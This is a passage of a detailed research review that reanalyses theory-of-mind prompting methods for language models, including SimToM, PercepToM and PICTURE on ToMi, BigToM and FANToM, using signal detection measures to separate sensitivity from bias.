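Besides the examples, the ToMi prompt gained a rule that characters don't know what happened before they entered, and the BigToM prompt broke the task into smaller steps. The baselines got no examples, although examples help there too. When Gandhi and colleagues added one ordinary example of a question and its answer, GPT-4's accuracy on false-belief questions about actions rose from 81% to 98%, in the version of the stories that leaves the character's first belief unstated. With SimToM and no example, GPT-4 scored 90% on such questions. One ordinary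 example therefore seems to have helped GPT-4, the strongest model of the time, at least as much as filtering did.

### Filters made by people

In the last variant, Wilf and colleagues had four paid annotators, rather than the model, filter the stories. They gave the annotators the same instructions as GPT-3.5 and told them to keep only sentences from the original. Like the model, the annotators did not see the questions. GPT-3.5 then answered from the filtered stories and got 96% of the false-belief questions right on both datasets.

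GPT-3.5 made most of its errors in deciding what the character knew. On ToMi's false-belief questions, it got 19% wrong with its own filter and 4% wrong with the human filter. On BigToM, its error rate fell from 29.5% to 4%. The human filter therefore removed roughly four in five errors on ToMi and more on BigToM. Wilf and colleagues conclude that models with human-level perspective-taking could nearly solve the existing benchmarks.

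The conclusion holds for BigToM, where accuracy across all questions was 98%. For ToMi, it holds only for false beliefs, because overall accuracy was 82%. Wilf and colleagues attribute the shortfall to question types that don't test this kind of simulation, including true-belief questions. The test consists of 40% false-belief questions, 40% true-belief questions, and 20% factual questions. GPT-3.5 got all the factual questions right with its own filter. If it also did so here, its accuracy of 96% on false beliefs and 82% overall means it got only 59% of the true-belief questions right.

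A filter can't help with ToMi's true-belief questions, because both containers stay in the story. GPT-3.5's zero-shot accuracy on these questions was 54.25%, only slightly above chance. Its 96% accuracy on false-belief questions shows only that it could find the right answer once people had removed the competing one.

### Separating sensitivity from bias

GPT-3.5's weakness on true beliefs also raises a doubt about the false-belief gains. A prompt might help a model identify who missed an event, or it might make the model more likely to give the outdated answer, whoever the question is about. Both would raise false-belief accuracy, but the second would also lower true-belief accuracy.

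The smaller Llama's result on BigToM looks like a case of the second kind. Filtering raised its false-belief accuracy by 23 points, from 47.5% to 70.5%, and lowered its true-belief accuracy by almost 16 points, from 59.75% to 44.0%. Its overall accuracy rose by less than 4 points.

Signal detection theory is a standard tool in psychology for separating the two effects. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) describes tasks in which a person must say whether a signal is present, such as a faint tone in some trials of a hearing test. Someone who says yes more readily will detect more tones but also report more that were never there. Sensitivity is the ability to tell trials with a tone from trials without one, and response bias is the general readiness to say yes. The hit rate (the proportion of tones detected) and the overall proportion of correct answers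 both depend on sensitivity and response bias together.

The theory assumes that each trial gives the listener some amount of evidence, and that the listener says yes when the evidence passes a threshold, called the criterion. Evidence varies from trial to trial, so it forms one bell curve for trials with a tone and another for trials without. Lowering the criterion raises both the hit rate and the rate of false alarms, but the distance between the curves stays the same. That distance, in standard deviations, is the measure of sensitivity, d′. Notes from the University of Birmingham give the formula

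d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate. The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve: z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1, and z(0.16) is about −1. A d′ of 0 means that the listener can't tell the trials apart.

For belief questions, the false-belief stories can play the part of the tone, and the outdated answer ("in the basket") the part of saying yes. H is then the false-belief accuracy. F is the proportion of true-belief questions that get the outdated answer, and because there are only two options, that equals 1 minus the true-belief accuracy:

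d′ = z(false-belief accuracy) − z(1 − true-belief accuracy)

Wilf and colleagues don't report d′, but their tables contain everything needed to calculate it. For the smaller Llama on BigToM:

- Zero-shot: z(0.475) − z(0.4025) = −0.063 + 0.247 = 0.18
- SimToM: z(0.705) − z(0.56) = 0.539 − 0.151 = 0.39

Both values are low. With 400 questions of each kind, each value has a standard error of about 0.09, so even the increase could be due to chance. Most of the 23-point gain on false beliefs reflects a greater tendency to give the outdated answer.

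GPT-4 on ToMi is a very different case:

- Zero-shot: z(0.255) − z(0.0925) = −0.659 + 1.326 = 0.67
- SimToM: z(0.8775) − z(0.1825) = 1.163 + 0.906 = 2.07

Here sensitivity (d′) tripled with SimToM. It reached only 0.95 with chain of thought, which raised GPT-4's false-belief accuracy but lowered its true-belief accuracy by 29 points. SimToM's improvement was also concentrated on first-order questions, as one would expect from its design. On these, d′ rose from about 0.5 to 3.1, compared with a rise from 0.9 to 1.4 on second-order questions, for which SimToM filters the story only once.

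The same theory has a measure of bias, c, which is the distance of the criterion from the point where neither answer is favoured. Here a positive c means a bias towards the real state of the world, and a negative c means a bias towards the outdated answer. Filtering changed GPT-4's c on ToMi from 0.99 to −0.13, which removed a strong bias, and it also raised sensitivity. For the smaller Llama on BigToM, c went from 0.15 to −0.35, so a weak bias towards the real state of the world became a somewhat stronger bias towards the outdated answer.

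GPT-3.5 on BigToM falls between these cases. Its d′ was 1.16 zero-shot, 1.85 with chain of thought and 2.00 with SimToM. SimToM clearly beat the zero-shot prompt, but its advantage over chain of thought is too small to distinguish from chance, even though the two prompts' false-belief scores differ by 14 points.

SimToM compares better with chain of thought under the stricter rule that Gandhi and colleagues use, which requires a correct answer to both versions of a story. The tables don't give these joint scores, but we can calculate limits from them. SimToM missed 29.5% of one version and 7.25% of the other, so it must have got both right in at least 63.25% of the stories. Chain of thought can have scored at most 56.25%, because a model can't get both versions right more often than it gets the harder one right. The two measures disagree because the joint rule penalises bias and d′ ignores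 it. With chain of thought, GPT-3.5 could tell the two kinds of story apart nearly as well as with SimToM, but its answers were more biased towards the real state of the world. Removing such a bias is useful to someone who wants correct answers, but it is weaker evidence that filtering makes a model better at working out what people know.

### Limits of the calculation

d′ is independent of bias only if both curves are normal and equally wide, and Stanislaw and Todorov point out that this can't be checked from yes-or-no answers. d′ is also unstable when scores are close to 100%, because the answers to a few questions can then change z considerably.

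The Llama models' refusals, which Wilf and colleagues counted as wrong answers, are a more serious problem. On a true-belief question, the formula treats a refusal as the outdated answer. Suppose a model answers every question and is right 80% of the time on both true-belief and false-belief questions. Its d′ is 1.68. If it instead declines 30% of each kind and is still right on 80% of the rest, its accuracy falls to 56% on both and its d′ falls to 0.30, although it understands the stories as well as before.

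Something similar probably happened on ToMi. Without filtering, the smaller Llama scored 28.25% on false beliefs and 50.75% on true beliefs, which gives a d′ of −0.56. Random guessing would give about 0, and refusals are the most likely reason the figure is so far below that. Fewer refusals may also account for part of the apparent gain from filtering, since SimToM's ToMi prompt included an instruction to the Llama models not to say that they lacked information, and the zero-shot prompt did not. With SimToM, the larger Llama's accuracy on the factual questions rose from 76.0% to 90.5%. Those questions aren't about anyone's beliefs, so a drop in refusals explains the rise more easily than perspective-taking does.

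*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) also finds that sensitivity and bias do not always go together. The researchers gave 41 models 192 short passages in which one character puts an object somewhere and a second character moves it, with the first either present or absent. They avoided refusals by measuring how probable each location was as the next word after a phrase such as "John looks for the book in the", instead of asking for an answer. Fourteen of the models reliably shifted towards the old location when the first character had been absent. The best models got 74.5% of the passages right, and the human participants about 83%.

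The wording of the last sentence also affected answers. Both models and people favoured the old location more when the sentence said that John "thinks" the book is somewhere than when it said where he "looks". Trott and colleagues suggest that "thinks" weakly implies that the belief is wrong. People were far more sensitive than any of the models to whether the character had been present, but "thinks" affected them about as much as it affected the average model. A single verb can therefore move answers towards the outdated location without adding information about who saw what. Trott and colleagues didn't test instructions like SimToM's, which emphasise what a character doesn't know, but those could plausibly have a similar effect.

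### The rules in the ToMi prompt

For ToMi, SimToM's first prompt includes rules about who knows what, which the ordinary zero-shot and chain-of-thought prompts lack. Part of SimToM's lead could therefore come from these rules rather than from deleting parts of the story. To check, Wilf and colleagues added the rules to both baselines for GPT-3.5 and kept the full story in the prompt.

| GPT-3.5 on ToMi | False belief | True belief | Factual questions | All questions | d′ |
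|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 67.25 | 54.25 | 100.0 | 68.6 | 0.55 |
| Zero-shot with rules | 71.5 | 48.25 | 94.5 | 66.8 | 0.52 |
| Chain of thought | 34.0 | 77.5 | 97.5 | 64.1 | 0.34 |
| Chain of thought with rules | 78.75 | 48.0 | 79.5 | 66.6 | 0.75 |
| SimToM | 81.0 | 51.0 | 100.0 | 72.8 | 0.90 |

Adding the rules raised chain of thought's false-belief accuracy from 34.0% to 78.75%. SimToM's lead over chain of thought shrank from 47 points to just over 2, or nine questions out of 400. Zero-shot accuracy rose by only about 4 points. The rules seem to help mainly when the model can write out how they apply to the story.

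Wilf and colleagues read the same results differently, stating that the rules make no difference to the baselines and so do not inflate SimToM's advantage. That fits the scores for all questions, where chain of thought gained 2.5 points and zero-shot lost about 2, but not the false-belief scores, which the paper treats as the central test. Chain of thought's overall score hardly moved because its true-belief accuracy fell from 77.5% to 48.0%, which cancelled most of its improvement on false beliefs.

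Much of the rules' effect was to change the model's bias. Chain of thought leaned towards the real location without the rules (c = 0.58) and towards the outdated one with them (c = −0.42), almost exactly matching SimToM's bias (c = −0.43). The shift may have occurred because GPT-3.5 applied the rule about leaving too broadly and treated anyone who had left the room as ignorant of the move, even those who left after seeing it. The rules also made the model more sensitive, raising d′ from 0.34 to 0.75, an increase too large to put down to chance. SimToM's d′ was higher still, at 0.90, but not by enough to be sure that the filter added anything.

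SimToM still scored 6.2 points higher overall than chain of thought with rules. About two-thirds of that lead comes from the factual questions, on which the latter's accuracy dropped to 79.5%. Perhaps the model applied rules about people's knowledge to questions that weren't about people. Keeping the filter in a separate call may prevent that confusion. This would be an advantage of SimToM, but a different one from better reasoning about beliefs.

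This control covers only GPT-3.5 on ToMi. Wilf and colleagues report no run of GPT-4 with the rules and the whole story, so we don't know how much of its much larger gain on ToMi came from the rules. A shift in bias can't explain that gain, because GPT-4 improved over chain of thought on both true beliefs (by 20 points) and false beliefs (by 13.5). But the rules also made GPT-3.5 more sensitive, and they might have done the same for GPT-4 without any filter. No one ran SimToM on ToMi without the rules, either. BigToM has no comparable control, although its filtering prompt also contains hints that the baselines didn't get.

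Wilf and colleagues don't separately test the line "You are Sally" in SimToM's second prompt. A fair test would involve adding the line to a prompt with the whole story and removing it from a prompt with the filtered story, but they report neither. The single-prompt variant asks the model to imagine being the character, but it also asks for filtering, so its poor results don't show what the line contributes.

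## Tests that separate knowing who saw what from inferring a belief

The people who filtered stories for GPT-3.5 worked out which events the character had witnessed and removed the others from the prompt. GPT-3.5 then got 96% of the false-belief questions right, but it's unclear from that score which of the two steps helped. Jung and colleagues designed tests that separate them. One measures perception inference, or how well a model works out who witnessed what. The other gives the model the correct witnesses and measures perception-to-belief inference, or how well the model works out what a character believes.

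### Labelling the witnesses

Both tests need an answer key that lists the witnesses to every sentence. For Percept-ToMi, Jung and colleagues drew 600 stories, each with one question, from the corrected version of ToMi, with 150 for each combination of first- or second-order question and true or false belief. They generated the lists with SymbolicToM, checked 50 of them by hand, and corrected two recurring errors throughout the dataset. One involved the private opinions mentioned earlier. The other was that SymbolicToM listed no witnesses for sentences such as "The slacks is in the pantry", because the story names the pantry's room only in the next sentence.

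Percept-FANToM adds hand-made labels of who heard what to FANToM's short conversations. The labels count a person as hearing everything from the first time they speak until the end of the last farewell. Someone who listens before speaking therefore counts as absent until they speak, since the text doesn't show when they began to listen. One author labelled each conversation, and two authors' labels agreed on all 20 samples compared. Because the rules are so mechanical, this agreement shows that they are clear but doesn't show that they always match what a character would have heard.

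### Eight models on both tasks

In the perception task, the model receives the story and must return each sentence in JSON with a list of the characters who perceive what it describes. Under the prompt's rules, characters perceive everything in their own location and nothing elsewhere, and whoever performs an action perceives it. The score is the proportion of sentences with a correct list.

In the perception-to-belief task, the model receives the whole story in this JSON, with the correct lists already filled in, followed by the original question. For the kitchen story, the model would read that Omar moves the key to the jar and that only Omar perceived it, and would then have to say where Nina will look.

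The table gives the ToMi scores in percent, with true-belief stories before the slash and false-belief stories after it.

| Model | Perception inference | Belief question, plain story | Belief question, correct witness lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 22.8 / 58.5 | 79.2 / 23.7 | 82.4 / 43.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 93.4 / 95.0 | 73.9 / 78.0 | 98.0 / 72.3 |
| GPT-4o | 90.3 / 92.5 | 64.2 / 90.4 | 85.4 / 86.3 |
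| Claude 3 Haiku | 87.4 / 79.8 | 73.0 / 29.0 | 48.0 / 72.4 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 88.6 / 88.6 | 89.4 / 27.7 | 97.0 / 38.4 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 42.5 / 73.3 | 69.0 / 12.7 | 85.0 / 10.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 81.4 / 71.8 | 45.4 / 80.3 | 81.0 / 32.0 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 92.0 / 91.7 | 74.3 / 59.7 | 89.4 / 60.7 |

The models averaged 78.1% on perception inference in ToMi and 92.6% in FANToM. On FANToM, no model's score differed by more than 1.4 points between true-belief and false-belief conversations. On ToMi, the gap was less than 10 points for six of the eight models, all except GPT-3.5 and Gemini. Trouble working out who saw what therefore can't explain why most of these models scored so differently on true-belief and false-belief questions.

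These averages make the models look slightly better than they are, because every sentence counts equally and most don't affect the answer. ToMi stories have about a dozen sentences, so a model that is right on 90% of them gets about one list per story wrong. If that list is for the sentence about the move, a filter based on the lists will fail.

The correct lists made little difference to the average false-belief score, which rose from 50% to 52%. Jung and colleagues conclude that models have a limited ability to infer beliefs from perceptions. But some models' scores changed much more than the average. Claude 3 Haiku gained 43 points on false beliefs and lost 25 on true ones, while Llama 3 lost 48 on false beliefs and gained 36 on true ones. The lists seem mainly to have changed which answer these two models favoured. The lists helped more with true beliefs, where seven of the eight models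 improved and the average rose from 71% to 83%.

FANToM adds little here because the scores are so low. Jung and colleagues credit a model only if it correctly answers five types of question about the same fact. On false beliefs, no model did this for more than 2% of the facts without the lists or 5% with them.

They also report that models better at perception inference did not reliably answer more belief questions correctly. But with only eight models, a correlation must exceed about 0.7 to reach conventional significance, so the test could easily have missed a real relationship.

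### PercepToM and System 2 Attention

PercepToM uses the model's own witness lists to delete what the character missed. Jung and colleagues tested it on five models, leaving out GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini because they were weak at perception inference. They compared it with a plain prompt, chain of thought, and System 2 Attention. In System 2 Attention, a method by Jason Weston and Sainbayar Sukhbaatar, the model extracts the relevant part of a text and then answers from the extract. True-belief scores again come before the slash.

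| Dataset and model | Plain | Chain of thought | System 2 Attention | PercepToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi: GPT-4 Turbo | 73.9 / 78.0 | 70.0 / 93.0 | 68.2 / 72.7 | 82.4 / 100.0 |
| ToMi: GPT-4o | 64.2 / 90.4 | 73.4 / 98.7 | 53.2 / 93.3 | 65.9 / 91.5 |
| ToMi: Claude 3 Sonnet | 89.4 / 27.7 | 61.0 / 88.0 | 87.0 / 35.4 | 96.3 / 93.7 |
| ToMi: Llama 3 70B | 45.4 / 80.3 | 64.4 / 90.0 | 41.0 / 89.4 | 71.3 / 74.4 |
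| ToMi: Mixtral 8x22B | 74.3 / 59.7 | 56.7 / 63.0 | 75.0 / 35.7 | 72.7 / 96.4 |
| FANToM: GPT-4 Turbo | 9.6 / 1.7 | 6.6 / 7.9 | 1.5 / 1.9 | 16.2 / 30.6 |
| FANToM: GPT-4o | 7.7 / 1.7 | 15.3 / 24.1 | 0.0 / 0.6 | 11.7 / 56.6 |
| FANToM: Claude 3 Sonnet | 1.0 / 0.0 | 0.5 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 3.5 / 6.6 |
| FANToM: Llama 3 70B | 19.7 / 0.6 | 8.1 / 4.6 | 2.0 / 3.7 | 24.2 / 14.7 |
| FANToM: Mixtral 8x22B | 5.1 / 1.5 | 1.0 / 0.7 | 2.0 / 0.7 | 21.7 / 3.5 |

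System 2 Attention, which removes irrelevant text, is a useful baseline because a perspective filter also shortens the text and removes distractions, such as a character's opinion of an eggplant. If perspective filtering works for that reason, any method of cutting irrelevant text should work about as well. But Omar's move is relevant to a question about the key, so a relevance filter would normally keep it, while a filter for Nina's perspective has to delete it.

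On ToMi's false-belief questions, System 2 Attention averaged 65% across the five models, slightly below the plain prompt's 67%, while PercepToM averaged 91%. Removing distractions therefore doesn't explain the average gain, although GPT-4o and Llama 3 did better with System 2 Attention than with PercepToM. The scores don't show which sentences the models kept, but when prompted for "relevant" text, these two may have selected what was relevant to the character's knowledge. For other models, the extraction may have hurt performance by dropping a sentence like "Nina leaves the kitchen", which doesn't mention the key but explains why she is mistaken.

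Chain of thought did better against PercepToM on ToMi. It averaged 87% on false beliefs and beat PercepToM with the same two models, but it lowered true-belief accuracy for three of the five models.

The quality of the filter also affects accuracy. When Jung and colleagues ran SimToM on GPT-4o, the model got only 45.0% of ToMi's false-belief questions right, half its score with a plain prompt. Jeon and Lee later ran PercepToM on GPT-3.5, a model Jung and colleagues had left out, and false-belief accuracy on ToMi rose from 64.6% to 79.7%. On FANToM's false-belief questions, scored individually, PercepToM reached only 25.3%, compared with 49.1% for chain of thought.

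### Inhibition and the effect of deletion

PercepToM's results depend on the model's own lists, which contain errors. Jung and colleagues also ran the method with the correct lists to isolate the effect of deletion. The next table gives the averages of the five models' ToMi scores.

| Witness lists | Events the character missed | True belief | False belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | In the prompt | 69.4 | 67.2 |
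| Correct | In the prompt | 90.2 | 57.9 |
| The model's own | Deleted | 77.7 | 91.2 |
| Correct | Deleted | 79.3 | 98.5 |

With the correct lists, deletion raised the average false-belief score from 57.9% to 98.5%. Jung and colleagues attribute the difference to weak inhibitory control. In psychology, inhibitory control is the ability to ignore irrelevant stimuli while pursuing a goal, and studies of children have linked it to the development of theory of mind. Jeon and Lee define inhibition in language models purely by behaviour, as answering correctly even though the prompt contains events the character does not know about. Deleting those events removes the need for inhibition.

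Weak inhibition explains the false-belief results but not the true-belief results, where four of the five models did worse with deletion than with the lists. In a true-belief story the character saw the move, so the model doesn't need to suppress what it knows about the move.

Jung and colleagues remark that a correct filter turns a false-belief question into a simple true-belief scenario. The model now has the same information as the character, and what the text says about the key is what Nina believes. This assumes that people believe what they perceive. Lei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Perspective*, state the same idea as a rule:

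P ⊨ Bₐφ if and only if Pᵃ ⊨ φ

Here P is a sequence of events together with the state of the world after each, and Pᵃ is that sequence as character a knows it. φ is a statement such as "the key is in the drawer", Bₐφ means that a believes φ, and ⊨ means "makes true". A belief question about the story becomes a factual question about the character's version of it. For second-order questions, the method applies the rule twice, once for each character.

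Lei and colleagues argue that selecting the observed events is not enough, because people still have beliefs while they are out of the room. Their method therefore fills each moment a character missed with the character's previous beliefs, updated with anything the character learned in the meantime. With this method, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5 answered every question correctly on Hi-ToM, a benchmark with questions up to the fourth order.

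A high score after such a filter, or after a human-made one, shows only that the model can find the right answer once the competing answer has been removed. With correct lists and deletion, GPT-4o answered 99.3% of the false-belief questions correctly but only 66.0% of the true-belief questions, in which both locations remain.

With SymbolicToM, the same five models answered at least 99.7% of the true-belief questions correctly, even with two locations. Jung and colleagues suspect this is because SymbolicToM also replaces the belief question with a factual one. If so, asking about a person rather than an object leads to errors even when that person knows everything the model was told. Models may treat such a question as a sign that the person is mistaken.

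### Why human filters helped and correct lists did not

The result with human-made filters suggests that models fail because they can't work out who saw what, but models given correct lists of who saw what still failed. The human annotators had also deleted the unseen events, which the lists left in the prompt. When Jung and colleagues combined correct lists with deletion, all five models scored between 97% and 99.3% on false beliefs, much like GPT-3.5 with the human filters.

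Identifying witnesses is a bottleneck for methods that delete text, because errors in the witness lists carry over into the filtered story. Llama 3 scored 74.4% with its own lists and 98.0% with the correct ones, but GPT-4 Turbo already scored 100% with its own.

The choice of model also matters. Wilf and colleagues used GPT-3.5 for the human-filter experiment. It had the lowest perception scores on ToMi of all eight models, so human filters could correct many mistakes that GPT-4 Turbo would not have made.

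### Whether the models misread the lists

Another possible explanation is that the models had trouble with the JSON. Deleting the unseen events also removed the lists of names, turned the JSON back into ordinary sentences, and introduced those sentences as scenes that the character knows about. Any of these changes might have helped. Llama 3's false-belief score fell from 80.3% to 32.0%, which is hard to explain unless the JSON caused trouble, since a model that could ignore the lists should have done no worse than before.

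The format may have made the models favour the object's real location, which would raise true-belief scores and lower false-belief ones, as happened with GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama 3. This is more plausible than a general inability to read the format, which should have lowered true-belief scores too. Those scores rose for seven of the eight models, and most of the models could also write such lists fairly accurately themselves.

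Jeon and Lee provide evidence that the wording matters. They took the witness labels from Percept-ToMi and wrote "does not know that" into the story before each event the character had missed. False-belief accuracy rose substantially, even though the story still included every event, so the models could use the information in some form. But with this wording, the model also no longer has to infer from a missing name that the character doesn't know about an event, so the result doesn't show whether the JSON or that inference caused the difficulty. A direct test would put the filtered story in JSON, or the witness lists in plain sentences.

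### Later tests on newer models

The closest repeat is in *CogRSI* by Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026), who ran PercepToM on Qwen3.5, a 35-billion-parameter model from 2026, with its extended reasoning switched off. Their own method, also called CogRSI, keeps the whole ToMi story and labels each sentence with the characters who witnessed it. It takes a vote over six answers, four from the labelled story and two from the plain one, and settles close votes with a written rule about what characters can know. The table shows their results on 576 Percept-ToMi questions, including results for self-consistency, which here uses six chains of thought about the plain story.

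| Method | Witness lists | False belief, first-order | False belief, second-order | True belief, first-order | True belief, second-order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency | None | 84.8 | 92.1 | 56.6 | 5.6 |
| PercepToM | The model's own | 89.0 | 1.9 | 56.9 | 47.2 |
| PercepToM | Correct | 87.8 | 72.7 | 57.3 | 19.0 |
| CogRSI | The model's own | 89.9 | 92.6 | 56.6 | 2.8 |
| CogRSI | Correct | 89.2 | 90.5 | 66.0 | 35.4 |

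The unseen events no longer cause the failure that Jung and colleagues found. When given the whole story, Qwen3.5 did about as well on first-order false beliefs as it did when the unseen events were deleted, and better on second-order ones. But its second-order score doesn't show understanding, because it got nearly all the matching true-belief questions wrong.

Adding correct witness lists to the whole story helped here mainly with true beliefs, as it had in 2024. The second-order score rose from 2.8% to 35.4%, which is still poor. Zheng and colleagues found that the witnesses Qwen3.5 named were almost always right, but that it named only 38% of the true witnesses on one dataset (apparently ToMi) and 74% on the other. A witness left off the list appears not to know what happened, which would explain the errors on true beliefs. Perception inference was therefore a weak step for this model.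 The prompt may have contributed, since it allowed empty lists and warned against inventing witnesses.

Zheng and colleagues also compared marking with deletion by putting PercepToM's filtered stories into their own method and keeping everything else the same. Marked stories scored 1.3 points higher on average across several benchmarks of narrated stories, and 6.3 points higher on Hi-ToM, where filters remove context that higher-order questions need. On a larger ToMi sample, though, SimToM's deletion filter scored highest, with 84.6% against 67.9% for chain of thought and 66.0% for CogRSI. This advantage doesn't extend to other kinds of stories.

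On FANToM, correct lists raised accuracy on belief questions from about 80% to 91% for both PercepToM and CogRSI. CogRSI also deletes unheard remarks when the question is about a belief in a conversation. The strictest score, which also requires knowing who else has the information, stayed low. In Zheng and colleagues' runs, the official scoring program printed a higher summary score than the individual answers supported. It is unclear whether this affected PercepToM's FANToM scores from 2024.

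*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* tests an adapted version of SimToM that does not delete the information the character lacks. Its second prompt contains both the model's notes on the character's perspective and the original story. The model is told to use only the notes, so it still has to ignore what the character doesn't know.

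## Prompts that help while leaving the whole story in view

A prompt can help without deleting the unseen events. In the experiment mentioned above, Jeon and Lee labelled each of these events with the words "does not know that", which raised false-belief accuracy without lowering true-belief accuracy for any of the models.

The true-belief result is weaker evidence than it seems, because when Nina witnesses everything, no sentence gets the label and the model reads the same prompt as before. The labels also came from an answer key. In a usable method, the model has to write the labels itself, and it may mark something Nina saw as something she missed.

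### How PICTURE works

Jeon and Lee presented such a method, PICTURE, in July 2026. It uses two calls. The first contains the whole story, the main question about Nina, and the further question "What events does and does not Nina know about?" The model has to think step by step to answer the main question. For ToMi, the prompt also includes the same three rules about who knows what as SimToM's prompt. In a good reply, the model goes through the eight events, notes that Nina doesn't know about events 6 and 7, and concludes that she will look in the drawer. The second call contains the model's reply, the line "You are Nina" and the main question, but not the story.

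The model therefore sees the whole story only during the first call, when it does most of its reasoning and usually reaches an answer. PICTURE differs from SimToM in how it treats unseen events, but also in letting the model see the question before considering who saw what and explain its reasoning as it goes.

The table gives false-belief accuracy in percent, with GPT-3.5 before the slash and GPT-4o after it. Plan-and-Solve is a general method of prompting the model to make a plan and then carry it out.

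| Method | BigToM | ToMi | FANToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 41.1 / 88.6 | 64.6 / 80.2 | 10.8 / 52.5 |
| Chain of thought | 56.1 / 90.2 | 55.3 / 83.3 | 49.1 / 76.8 |
| Plan-and-Solve | 55.6 / 85.9 | 59.2 / 89.1 | 44.9 / 76.4 |
| PercepToM | 45.7 / 87.5 | 79.7 / 88.1 | 25.3 / 79.4 |
| SimToM | 70.4 / 91.5 | 81.0 / 88.1 | 27.0 / 79.6 |
| PICTURE | 86.0 / 96.5 | 83.5 / 90.5 | 58.1 / 91.5 |

PICTURE scored highest on all three datasets, and did so with two Llama 2 models as well. Across the twelve combinations of model and dataset, it beat the best competing prompt by 7.3 points on average. (For GPT-3.5 on BigToM, a breakdown by question type in the same paper gives 88.6% instead of 86.0%.)

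The SimToM scores for GPT-3.5 are almost identical to those of Wilf and colleagues. For GPT-4o on ToMi, however, Jeon and Lee measured 88.1% with SimToM, whereas Jung and colleagues had measured 45.0%. The two teams used different samples of questions, but that can hardly explain a gap of 43 points, so the prompts or the versions of GPT-4o probably differed too. Jeon and Lee's version of the PercepToM prompts also differs from the original, since it includes the line "You are Nina".

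On ToMi, PICTURE's lead in false-belief accuracy is small, but with GPT-4o its lead across all questions is much larger, at 91.8% against 79.4% for SimToM. Both methods got every factual question right, so nearly all of that lead must come from true-belief questions. (The paper's true-belief scores for ToMi don't fit its overall scores, so the overall scores are safer to use.) True-belief questions don't require inhibition, so better inhibition can't be PICTURE's biggest benefit to GPT-4o on ToMi. Going through the events one at a time may help the model keep track of the key.

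The models in the main comparison date from 2023 and 2024. Jeon and Lee also tested three small models from 2024 and 2025: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. PICTURE again scored highest on every dataset, but with each of these models it led the next-best method on FANToM's false beliefs by only about two points. Jeon and Lee tested no large model from 2025 or 2026.

### Why filtering did badly on FANToM

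With GPT-3.5, SimToM scored 27.0% on FANToM's false-belief questions, while ordinary chain of thought scored 49.1%. SimToM also did worse than chain of thought with both Llama 2 models. With GPT-4o and the three newer models it did better, by margins ranging from slight to large, so SimToM seems to fall behind chain of thought only with older models.

Each question has two options. In one conversation, Elena tells Kobe what she finds hardest about being a parent while Richard is away collecting a delivery. The options are that Richard believes her challenge is balancing protection with independence, or that he is unaware of her challenge. A filter can delete Elena's remark, but the first option repeats it. The model then has to detect that nothing in the remaining text supports that option.

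GPT-3.5 strongly favoured the informed option, as its high true-belief scores show. The table gives false-belief accuracy before the slash and true-belief accuracy after it. It also gives the sensitivity measure d′, calculated from the two accuracies as before, with "unaware" counted as the outdated answer.

| Method on FANToM | GPT-3.5 | d′ | GPT-4o | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 10.8 / 96.1 | 0.53 | 52.5 / 89.0 | 1.29 |
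| Chain of thought | 49.1 / 77.2 | 0.72 | 76.8 / 85.4 | 1.79 |
| PercepToM | 25.3 / 97.6 | 1.31 | 79.4 / 92.7 | 2.27 |
| SimToM | 27.0 / 91.8 | 0.78 | 79.6 / 84.5 | 1.84 |
| SimToM with chain of thought | 52.8 / 69.9 | 0.59 | not tested | |
| PICTURE | 58.1 / 77.6 | 0.96 | 91.5 / 79.6 | 2.20 |

By this measure, GPT-3.5 distinguished the two kinds of question about as well with SimToM as with chain of thought, and better with PercepToM than with any other method. PercepToM's d′ is less certain because its true-belief score is close to 100%. Chain of thought scored higher on false beliefs largely because it made the model more likely to answer "unaware" to both kinds of question.

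The same applies to PICTURE's lead over PercepToM with GPT-4o. PICTURE scored 12 points higher on false beliefs and 13 points lower on true beliefs, with nearly the same d′. Its overall score is higher, 87.3% against 84.1%, because about two-thirds of the questions test false beliefs.

The row for SimToM with chain of thought comes from Jeon and Lee's test of whether PICTURE does better only because it lets the model reason. They kept SimToM's filter and had GPT-3.5 reason step by step about the filtered story. False-belief accuracy rose from 70.4% to 74.2% on BigToM and hardly changed on ToMi, which supports their conclusion that reasoning alone does not account for PICTURE's results. On FANToM, however, false-belief accuracy rose from 27.0% to 52.8%, closing more than four-fifths of the gap to PICTURE. True-belief accuracy on FANToM fell by 22 points, so here too the change was mostly one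 of bias. Jeon and Lee did not run this test with PercepToM.

Not all filtering methods fall behind on FANToM. Agentic-ToM, a 2025 method that lets the model call separate tools to analyse a character's view, reached 64.5% on the false-belief questions with GPT-3.5, 6 points more than PICTURE. However, it needs more computation, and PICTURE beat it by about 10 points on the other two datasets.

### Whether output formats damage filtering

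Strict output formats, which Jeon and Lee blame for filtering errors, are only one possible cause of these errors. In one of their examples from BigToM, a baker named Amaury takes a jar of raisins, and his assistant accidentally swaps it for a jar of sultanas. In the story's last sentence, Amaury does not notice the swap. GPT-3.5's filter kept the swap and removed only that sentence, which was the one clue to Amaury's mistake. The model then answered "sultanas".

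With PICTURE, the model also began with a mistake, writing that Amaury was aware of the swap. It then wrote that he had not noticed and reached the right answer. A model can correct itself this way while it is still reasoning, but SimToM's instructions for ToMi forbid any explanation.

In a sample of 50 false-belief questions from ToMi, SimToM's filter kept events the character had missed in 18% of cases and deleted events the character knew about in 30%. PICTURE's replies contained the corresponding mistakes in 2% and 6% of cases. These differences are large even for a small sample checked by hand, but they could come from the format, the ban on explaining, or seeing the question in advance.

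*Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024), the study Jeon and Lee cite for the effect of formats, found that strict formats can hinder reasoning but improve classification. Filtering is partly classification, since the model must mark each event as known or unknown, so the finding could support either prediction. Two studies from 2026 give more detail, though neither tested questions about beliefs.

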